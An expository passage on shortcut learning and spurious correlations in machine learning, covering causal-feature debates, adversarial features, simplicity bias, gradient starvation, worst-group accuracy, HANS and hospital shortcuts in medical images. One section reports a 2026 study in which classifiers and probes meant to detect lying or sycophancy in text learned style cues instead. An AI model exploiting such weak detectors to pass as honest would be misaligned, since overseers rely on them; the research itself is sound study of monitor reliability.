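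The two positions are closer than they look, because Gardner and colleagues judge a feature by what the system is for. They accept that the word "amazing" is useful to a system that only has to sort reviews, but they call it a red herring if the aim is a machine that understands how language expresses opinions.

### Do causal features work better in new places?

In theory, a model that predicts an outcome only from its causes should generalize best to a new population. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, mostly about people, such as predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed and which patients will die in hospital. Each data set covers several groups, so they trained models on some groups and tested them on another.

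They sorted the features by hand, using published research. For diabetes, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They called obesity and diet "arguably causal" because they affect the disease but the disease also affects them.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within statistical error, on both familiar and new groups. Their accuracy also generally fell no further on new groups than other models' accuracy did. Five of the tasks included features that were clearly effects of the label. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar groups and sometimes did extremely badly in new ones. But adding them to the causes of the label improved accuracy in new groups in all five tasks.

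Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in how they had sorted the features by removing causal features one at a time and by trying 500 random sets of features per task. Almost none of these sets beat using all the features. The exception was in a task that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly, where accuracy in new groups improved without the feature that records the skill being tested, such as rounding. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so the exception does not support the case for causal features.

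The causal models had little to work with, which helps explain the result. For deaths in hospital, only five of 7,491 features counted as causes. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone, as the rule based on dust did.

The theory also promises less than it may seem to. It says that, under its assumptions, the causal model has the smallest worst-case error:

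$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, ℓ is again the penalty, and Q ranges over every population that interventions on the features could produce, however extreme. Guarding against the worst case sacrifices some performance if that case never occurs. In the lung example, the cough rule beats calling everyone healthy until more than 10% of healthy people cough. A rise from 5% to 8% would reduce its advantage but not remove it.

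Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation. Two populations may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features may have the same chance of having the label in both. If so, the best rule for one population is also the best for the other, regardless of which features cause the label.

The study is strong evidence against the advice to discard every feature that is not a cause, at least for tables like these. It has no bearing on questions about interventions. High blood pressure can help to predict diabetes, but if it is only an effect, lowering it will not cure the disease. Nastl and Hardt say that the study does not refute the theory, but they conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that those who favour causal methods bear the burden of proof.

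### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models had done worst. Several of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were the ones whose relationship with the label changed most between groups. For many of the other features, that relationship hardly changed. If a model has all the causes, their relationship with the label should be stable, so either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or some causes were missing from the data.

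They then simulated data in which one feature x is a cause and the others, r, are not:

$$y = ax + s\,b^{\top}r + \text{noise}$$

In training, s was 1. The model with all the features did better when s was still 1 in the test, but the causal model did better when s was −1, which reversed every non-causal correlation. This confirms the theory but gives little evidence of how often such reversals happen. Nastl and Hardt had reported similar simulations. The complaint about the sorting also partly supports their argument, because if people who consult the medical and social research cannot pick out the stable features, a developer will struggle to do so too.

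Another objection is that the usual test sets contain the wrong kind of shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examined leading benchmarks and concluded that most lack shifts in which relying on a spurious correlation does harm, so a model that does so would lose nothing on them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that average scores can hide the harm. In some test sets, the researchers found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the examples, on which models with higher accuracy on data like their training data did worse. Because the researchers were searching for such subsets, the finding doesn't show how often a user would meet these failures.

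The original pattern also appears in work that favours causal methods. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that predicts from direct causes only, trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones. A later version trained on all the variables did even better.

Kostin and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results, at least for linear models. They consider a developer who has plenty of data from the old population, a few labelled examples from the new one, and a list of feature sets that might be stable. Let Δ be the gap in error, in the new population, between the best set on the list and its rivals. If the old data are plentiful enough and the populations not too different in other ways, the number of new examples needed to exploit the best set is of the order of

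$$\frac{\log(\text{number of sets})}{\Delta}$$

No method can do it reliably with far fewer. Large changes in the causal processes make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very different, and may add little to the data when the change is mild.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Some features are so unlike anything a person would use that researchers long thought a model was malfunctioning when it relied on them. In one famous case, a network labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a human to notice. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

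Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these errors come from real patterns in the data. For labels *y* of +1 or −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each input:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

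A useful feature that is not robust helps on ordinary pictures, but an adversary can turn it against the model.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures very slightly until an existing classifier gave the wrong answer, then used that wrong answer as the new label. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set seemed mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. It could not have learned to do this from the visible animals, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

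This rules out overfitting as a full explanation, because accidents of one training set would not have helped on new photographs. The result does not explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network and do not directly use predictive features.

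Whether the invisible patterns count as structure also depends on the question. They are good evidence of an unaltered photograph's label, but they don't determine which animal it shows, because a photograph of a dog can still show a dog after someone alters them.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) connects this to Nelson Goodman's old puzzle about induction. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations do not show which to expect in future. People naturally expect green, perhaps because evolution shaped them to, but a network need not generalize the same way.

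Buckner thinks some of the patterns that only networks detect may be real and scientifically valuable, for example in predicting how proteins fold. Others may be like lens flare, which can help with prediction but comes from the camera, not the scene. Both kinds of pattern would produce high accuracy on new photographs, so that accuracy can't be used to tell them apart.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

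In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that machine learning researchers rarely discuss causation when they call a correlation spurious. They usually mean that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, that it will not hold in new data, that a person would not use it, or that using it does harm.

These standards often disagree with the statistical meaning and with each other. Bright nights and large tides go together because both depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but it is stable enough to predict tides. A medical program may outperform doctors by using features no doctor would use. We also can't take literally the requirement that a correlation hold in general, because we can always imagine data in which it fails.

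Detecting online abuse is the hardest of these cases. Posts that mention minority groups are more likely to be abusive, because those groups are frequent targets. The correlation is real and stable, but a filter that relies on it will also penalise harmless posts in which people mention their own identity.

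## Why training often prefers the easier feature

In the experiment with stars and moons, a rule based on shape fitted the training pictures just as well as one based on position, so something other than the data must have led the network to use position.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Test accuracy then cannot identify the model that uses the structural feature, even if that model is among the best.

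Underspecification differs from cases where using the wrong feature makes a model more accurate on the data. One skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the doctors knew things that the photographs didn't show, the most accurate model for those photographs would have to use the ink. When a task is underspecified, a model that used the right feature would be just as accurate, but training may produce a different model.

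D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the numbers a model starts with. The models in a group scored equally well on ordinary test data but differed, sometimes widely, on altered inputs and on particular groups of cases, so the data alone can't explain their failures. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

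Part of the outcome is therefore due to chance. But shortcuts appear too regularly for chance to explain all of it, and researchers have found several ways training favours the salient feature.

### The preference for simple features

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, slightly changes its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of examples.

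In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which features this process picks up when any of several would predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts it takes to separate the two labels using that feature. One cut is enough if all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below, but it takes four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

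In one experiment, every image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images hardly changed the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs, so they were not too hard to learn.

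The preference can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues made a data set in which the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each of the more complex features was always right. The networks ignored the complex features and scored about 95%. The same kinds of network learned the complex features and scored 100% when the simple feature was removed.

These extreme results come from data built to make features compete. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supplied one for small networks and proved that the bias exists there. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones. This is plausible for grass and cows, but there is no general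 reason why the structural feature can't be simpler.

### Gradient starvation

A feature that a network learns early can also stop it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this and describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

The cause lies in the usual penalty for classification. Let *m* be the margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the right answer on an example. Each example then pushes on a weight in proportion to the size of the feature multiplied by an error signal:

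$$\text{error signal} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The signal is 0.5 when the model is undecided and close to zero when the model is confidently right.

Suppose a structural feature of size 1 and a salient feature of size 5 both match the label, and both weights start at zero. With a step size of 0.4, the first step raises the structural weight to 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 and the salient weight to 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1. The margin is then 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 5.2, so the error signal falls from 0.5 to about 0.005. Without the salient feature, the margin would be 0.2 and the error signal still 0.45. The structural feature is as informative as before, but the next update to its weight is only about a ninetieth of the first, because the model already gets these examples right.

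An example where the salient feature predicts the wrong answer would still have an error signal close to 1, so it is mainly these exceptions that can keep the structural feature growing.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues showed the effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training and several standard remedies against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

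They also proved a version of the effect for two features whose learning is linked. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature therefore reduces how much the network learns about the other, though not necessarily to zero. The proof treats the network's output as if it depended linearly on the weights, which is a good approximation only for extremely wide networks.

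Their remedy replaces the standard penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In their analysis, this removes the link between the features, so learning one no longer hinders learning the other.

### Why a shortcut can cost less

Gradient starvation concerns the order in which a network learns. A preference for small weights can favour a shortcut even after unlimited training.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Suppose the total must have the correct sign and a size of at least 1 on every training example. Many sets of weights may meet this requirement. With the usual loss function, gradient descent run for long enough approaches the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, apart from an overall scale that does not affect the answers.

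In an invented example, the structural feature has size 1 and always matches the label. The salient feature has size 5 and matches the label on all but 5 of 1,000 training examples. Each example also contains private noise of size 10, such as a pattern of specks in one photograph, that does not overlap with the noise in any other example.

A rule that uses only the structural feature needs a weight of 1, so its cost is 1² = 1.

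A rule that uses the salient feature needs a weight of only 0.2, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. This costs 0.04 and takes care of the 995 typical examples. On each exception, however, the salient feature contributes −1, so the private noise has to contribute +2 to bring the total to 1. Since the noise has length 10, this takes a weight of 0.2 and costs another 0.04. The whole cost is

$$0.2^2 + 5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24$$

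Both rules make no errors in training, but the shortcut's penalty is about a quarter as large. It relies on memorised specks to identify the five exceptions, and those specks don't help with new photographs, so it gets every new exception wrong.

A blend of the two rules makes the quantity being minimized slightly smaller still, at about 0.19. On a typical example, the structural feature contributes 0.19 to the total and the salient feature contributes 0.81. On a new exception, the total is 0.19 − 0.81 = −0.62, so the blend still gives the wrong answer.

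| Exceptions in training | Cost of structure alone | Cost of the shortcut | Blend on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.24 | Wrong |
| 24 | 1 | 1.00 | Undecided |
| 50 | 1 | 2.04 | Right |

The number of exceptions matters here, not their share of the data. A dataset ten times as large with the same mix would contain 50 exceptions, and memorising them all would be harder than using the structural feature.

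That escape depends on a structural feature that is never wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a case where the structural feature is noisy in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). A learner that relies on the structural feature must then memorise a fixed share of all the examples, while one that relies on the salient feature must memorise only the exceptions. Both numbers grow in proportion to the data, so more of the same data does not change which learner has less to memorise.

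One analysis suggests that a larger model can do worse because it has more room to memorise. The researchers trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender and blond men are rare, and gave extra weight to the rare groups. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training example did better on average, but their error on the worst group was above 60%.

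Discarding most of the common examples worked much better than giving the rare ones extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on these had an error of 15.1% on its worst group and about the same average error as the best small network. Removing typical examples leaves fewer noisy ones to memorise, so the network can use the structural rule with smaller weights. Giving rare examples extra weight does not change which set of network weights is smallest.

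### When the structural feature is always right

Removing private noise from the invented example makes the shortcut impossible. The total has to reach 1 both when the salient feature helps and when it hurts, and the smallest weights that achieve this give that feature zero weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from the mismatch between this result and practice. In a data set with just four kinds of point, such as cows and camels on grass and sand, the classifier with the smallest weights doesn't use the ground, however rare the exceptions are. Yet real classifiers use it even when the animal's shape is enough to determine the answer.

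They found two explanations. One is that real images vary, so a classifier needs larger weights to fit more of them. In a test with handwritten digits, the weights needed to separate all the images by shape grew with the number of images. Fitting only the few exceptions by shape takes much smaller weights, and the salient feature can deal with the rest. If *r* is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all the examples, the weight $w$ on a salient feature of size 1 satisfies

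$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With very few exceptions, *r* is close to zero and the salient feature has a weight close to 1 or higher. As *r* approaches 1, the salient feature's weight has to shrink towards zero. Nagarajan and colleagues observe that the weights grow but do not explain why, though they suspect that larger data sets contain more unusual images.

Their other explanation is that training stops too soon. In the four-point data, the first step increases the salient feature's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of examples on which that feature is right. At 95%, the increase is nine tenths of what it would be if the feature were always right. Later steps remove this early mistake, but the salient feature's relative influence can fall as slowly as 1/ln *t* after *t* steps. At that rate, the influence left after 1,000 steps takes until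 step 1,000,000 to halve.

To test this in neural networks, they first made a balanced data set in which every image appeared once with a matching salient feature and once with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The duplicates added no new images to fit, so the same weights could fit both data sets. But the networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the salient feature.

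### Measuring the strength of features

These results explain why training tends to favor a larger or simpler feature, but not how to predict which of two properties of a text a language model will learn more easily. In August 2026 a researcher published a large set of experiments on this question.

In the main example, a classifier has to tell computer code from prose, but all the code in its training data comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English. Sorting by code or prose and sorting by language therefore fit the data equally well. The researcher then tested the trained classifier on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules disagree, and it classified them by language.

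The experiments covered 37 features, including metaphors, a confident tone, a planted word, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Almost every pair could be tested this way in two directions, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests. Most of the contests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with public weights. Another language model wrote the passages, using the same topics for both labels.

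The researcher compared two ways to build a classifier from a language model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training and adjusts all its weights. Probing keeps the weights fixed and fits a linear classifier to the model's internal activity as it processes the passage.

One number per feature was enough to predict most of the results. Like chess ratings, the numbers matter only through their differences. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of two features, then

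$$\text{average log-odds in favour of } A \approx s_A - s_B$$

on the passages where the features disagree. The researcher left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from all the others and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. If one feature beat another and that one beat a third, the first also beat the third in at least 98% of cases.

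Features that mark the whole passage, such as its language or the use of leetspeak (digits in place of some letters), were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A developer who trains a lie detector on lies that share some feature of style could therefore easily end up with a style detector. Making the lies more blatant helped only a little. One passage, in which every sentence was false, claimed that underground engines drive the tides and that the Mediterranean rises six kilometres every Tuesday. The classifier had been trained on lies in emotional language and truths in a flat tone, so it classified this passage as true because its tone was flat.

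For probes, the researcher offers an explanation that resembles the cost calculation. Suppose that changing a passage from English to Spanish shifts the model's average internal activity by a vector *a*, and changing it from prose to code shifts it by *b*. A probe trained on Spanish code against English prose looks roughly along the direction *a* + *b*. Measured from the midpoint, Spanish prose then scores

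$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2\right)$$

so the feature that shifts the activity more decides the answer. This fits the probe results well but the fine-tuning results much less well, and the researcher could not find out why.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards it, but barely affected a probe. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked even when the intended feature was lying. In fine-tuning, harmful advice was also a noticeably stronger feature with the larger model, and the other safety-related features were somewhat stronger.

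Adding exceptions to the training data also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data, as in the earlier calculation. In another test, the researcher added a whole third group, such as English code labelled as code. The classifier then handled the missing fourth group correctly in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviour.

A single number for each feature's strength does not fully predict which feature a model will learn. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were nearly equal in strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, the kind of arbitrary variation that D'Amour and colleagues described. In about 40% of the fine-tuning runs with such closely matched features, the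 model learned neither and gave the same answer to almost everything.

AI systems wrote the study's code and ran its experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The researcher worries most about how the passages were generated.

### When the structural feature wins

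Recent theory makes it clearer when exceptions are numerous enough to matter. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a small network on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label on its own. A third input matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples, so it offers a simple shortcut.

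The network provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, meaning that λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, the network ends up right on nearly all typical examples and wrong on nearly all exceptions. This happens even with enough data to have learned the real rule if the shortcut had not been there.

When λ stays fixed, the shortcut stops growing once the model's confidence in it roughly matches its reliability, 1 − λ. In a simplified version with a single unit, the structural feature then grows at the rate

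$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. The structural feature can therefore take over in each case, but far more slowly when exceptions are rare. In simulations of the full network, some units learned the real rule while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this part of their evidence preliminary.

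Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how the amount of data affects the choice. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of the rule itself, which takes *L* bits, and the extra bits *D* needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. With *N* examples, the length to minimise is

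$$L + N \times D$$

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.3 bits per example, and a structural rule takes 1,000 bits, plus 0.05 per example. A third rule that also identifies where each example came from, as the pneumonia program did with hospitals, takes 10,000 bits to describe but no additional bits per example.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Structural rule | Rule that also uses the source |
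|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,500** | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | **10,000** |

More data first favours the structural rule, then a complicated rule that may fail on examples from a new source. Marty and colleagues found both changes in networks trained on a version of the coloured-digits test with added watermarks. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions relied partly on measurements of trained networks, because they estimated each rule's length from how quickly networks learned its feature alone. Real networks moved gradually from one feature to another, and the theory doesn't yet cover features that overlap.

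The theory also implies that what counts as "simple" depends on what a model has already learned. Earlier training on varied data can shorten the description of a structural rule, so the model learns it from fewer examples. This is one reason to be cautious about applying results from 2020 to large language models, since those results mostly concern small classifiers or networks trained from scratch.

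The preference for the easier feature depended less on the training method in the early results than in some later ones. Shah and colleagues found it with several optimisers (the procedures that turn error signals into weight changes), and switching to Adam, a popular one, did not help with the two crescents. But *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a synthetic task on which Adam made more use of the complex structural features, while SGD relied heavily on the simple spurious one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that larger steps can also help. With larger steps, an exception that the network got wrong could change the weights enough to undo a unit's growing reliance on the salient feature.

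Other recent theory supports the older account. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified network learns a stronger spurious feature faster. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can reduce the error on ordinary test data. When it does, a developer who chooses the model with the best test score will tend to choose one that relies on the spurious correlation.

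## Label flips in image and text classifiers

Editing one feature of an input and seeing whether the model's answer changes is a more direct check for a shortcut than any test score.

### Invariance and sensitivity tests

A label flip is a change in a classifier's answer after someone edits the input. If someone moves a cow from grass to sand in a photograph and the model's answer changes from "cow" to "camel", the label flip is an error. But if someone replaces the cow with a camel and keeps the grass, the answer should change.

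Moving the cow is a test of invariance, meaning that the answer stays the same when a feature that should not matter changes. Replacing the cow changes the structural feature, so it tests sensitivity, or whether the answer changes correctly in response.

A developer needs both invariance tests and sensitivity tests. A program that ignores the photograph and always answers "cow" passes every invariance test. With only two labels, a program that switches its answer after any edit passes every sensitivity test in which its first answer was right.

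### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), which also introduced the cows and camels, gives the best-known numerical example. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time.

They then coloured every digit red or green. The colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one training set, 80% in another of the same size, and only 10% in the test set.

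| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Both together | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When a learner pools the two training sets, the most accurate rule for that data uses colour and ignores shape. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the examples, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. Colour is therefore more likely to be right when the two disagree.

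Arjovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary network on these digits. It scored 87% in training and 17% on the test set, close to what the colour rule would score. A network given the same digits without colour scored 73% on the test set.

Colour predicts the label more reliably in one training set than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Ordinary training doesn't use this difference, but invariant risk minimisation tries to.

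Editing the images would expose the colour rule even without a special test set. The table shows how often four programs would respond correctly to recolouring a digit and to replacing a low digit with a high one of the same colour.

| Program | Answer stays the same after recolouring | Answer changes with the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 100% | 0% |
| Switches its answer after any edit | 0% | 100% |
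| Uses only colour | 0% | 0% |
| Uses only shape | 100% | 100% |

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Developers can also look for a shortcut by sorting the test data into groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made a popular test of this kind for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training data 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

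There are four combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group *g* the model does worst:

$$\min_g \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

An ordinary network was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time in its worst group. The average doesn't show this weakness because the groups differ so much in size. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, and the researchers weighted their average in the same proportions, so getting every such bird wrong would lower the average by little more than one percentage point.

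Much larger models can have the same fault. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of images with captions. Zhang and Ré, in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), tested models of this type on nine benchmarks without training them further. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was as much as 80.7 percentage points below the average.

The same measure works for text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise toxic online comments. It was right on 92.6% of comments overall. They also scored it separately on toxic and harmless comments that mention each of eight identities, such as a religion or a gender. In the worst of these 16 groups, its accuracy was 59.0%.

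To measure worst-group accuracy, someone must have thought of the salient feature and recorded it for every test example.

### Sentences that share their words

MNLI, like SNLI, is a set of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. When the second sentence follows from the first, the two often have words in common, so a learner can do well by counting shared words.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test designed to defeat this rule, called HANS, a name that recalls the horse Clever Hans. In every pair of sentences, all the words of the second also appear in the first, but the second follows from the first only half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". A program that always answered "entailment" would score 50%.

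BERT scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI test data. On HANS, it correctly labeled nearly all the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, but fewer than one in five of the pairs in which it did not.

How well a model generalizes also depends a good deal on chance in training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random choices. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

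Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the HANS test for their 2026 paper. BERT averaged 52.4%, hardly better than always answering "entailment". RoBERTa, a model with a similar design trained on about ten times as much text, averaged 74.5%.

The additional text did not help with every shortcut, however. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy on the toxic comments was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's. More text may help a model learn that word order matters, but it also contains more examples of identities mentioned in abuse.

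### Edits made by people

HANS sentences come from templates, which makes them uniform and a little odd. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues instead asked experts to edit real test examples by hand. A contrast set is a test example together with several slightly altered versions. Most of these versions have a different right answer, so a contrast set is mainly a sensitivity test.

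The researchers made contrast sets for ten existing data sets. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, a strong model of the time scored 86.1% on the original questions and 71.1% on the edited ones. It got every version right in only 59.0% of the sets. This measure is the most demanding because a model can't score well on it by always giving the same answer or by habitually switching answers.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to reverse the verdicts of film reviews while changing as little else as possible. Someone who turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one would therefore normally keep the word "horror".

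An older type of text network scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on edited ones, while BERT's score fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. In the same study, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight had learned to count "horror" against a film and "romantic" in its favour, although neither word indicates whether the reviewer liked it.

Six years later, HANS, the contrast sets and the edited reviews are less informative about the leading chat assistants, because the assistants may have been trained on the questions and answers. They may also have been trained on those in CLadder.

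### Hospital marks in medical images

The pneumonia program with the metal token comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues. They used scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from each of the other two sources.

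Medical researchers often measure such a program by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A program trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The fall is easier to understand after working out how well the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis. About 92% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, as did 20% of the scans without it. A program that gave every Mount Sinai scan a high score and every NIH scan a low one would have an AUC of about

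$$0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for this rule. It would be useless at Indiana, where every scan comes from the same place.

The problem was worse in the first year of COVID-19, when developers often took scans of infected patients from one collection and scans of everyone else from another. In those datasets, a scan's source predicted its label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a classifier trained on data like these, which had an AUC of 0.995 on new scans from the same sources and about 0.70 on scans from elsewhere.

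They also investigated which features of the scans affected the classifier's answer. Some were in the lungs, but others included the edges of the picture, the position of the shoulders, and the letters that technicians place beside a patient to mark left and right. When the researchers swapped these letters between scans of infected and uninfected patients, the classifier's scores changed. The swap was an invariance test, since the letters have no effect on the lungs.

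In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling deliberately trained networks to predict something that knee X-rays should not reveal, whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

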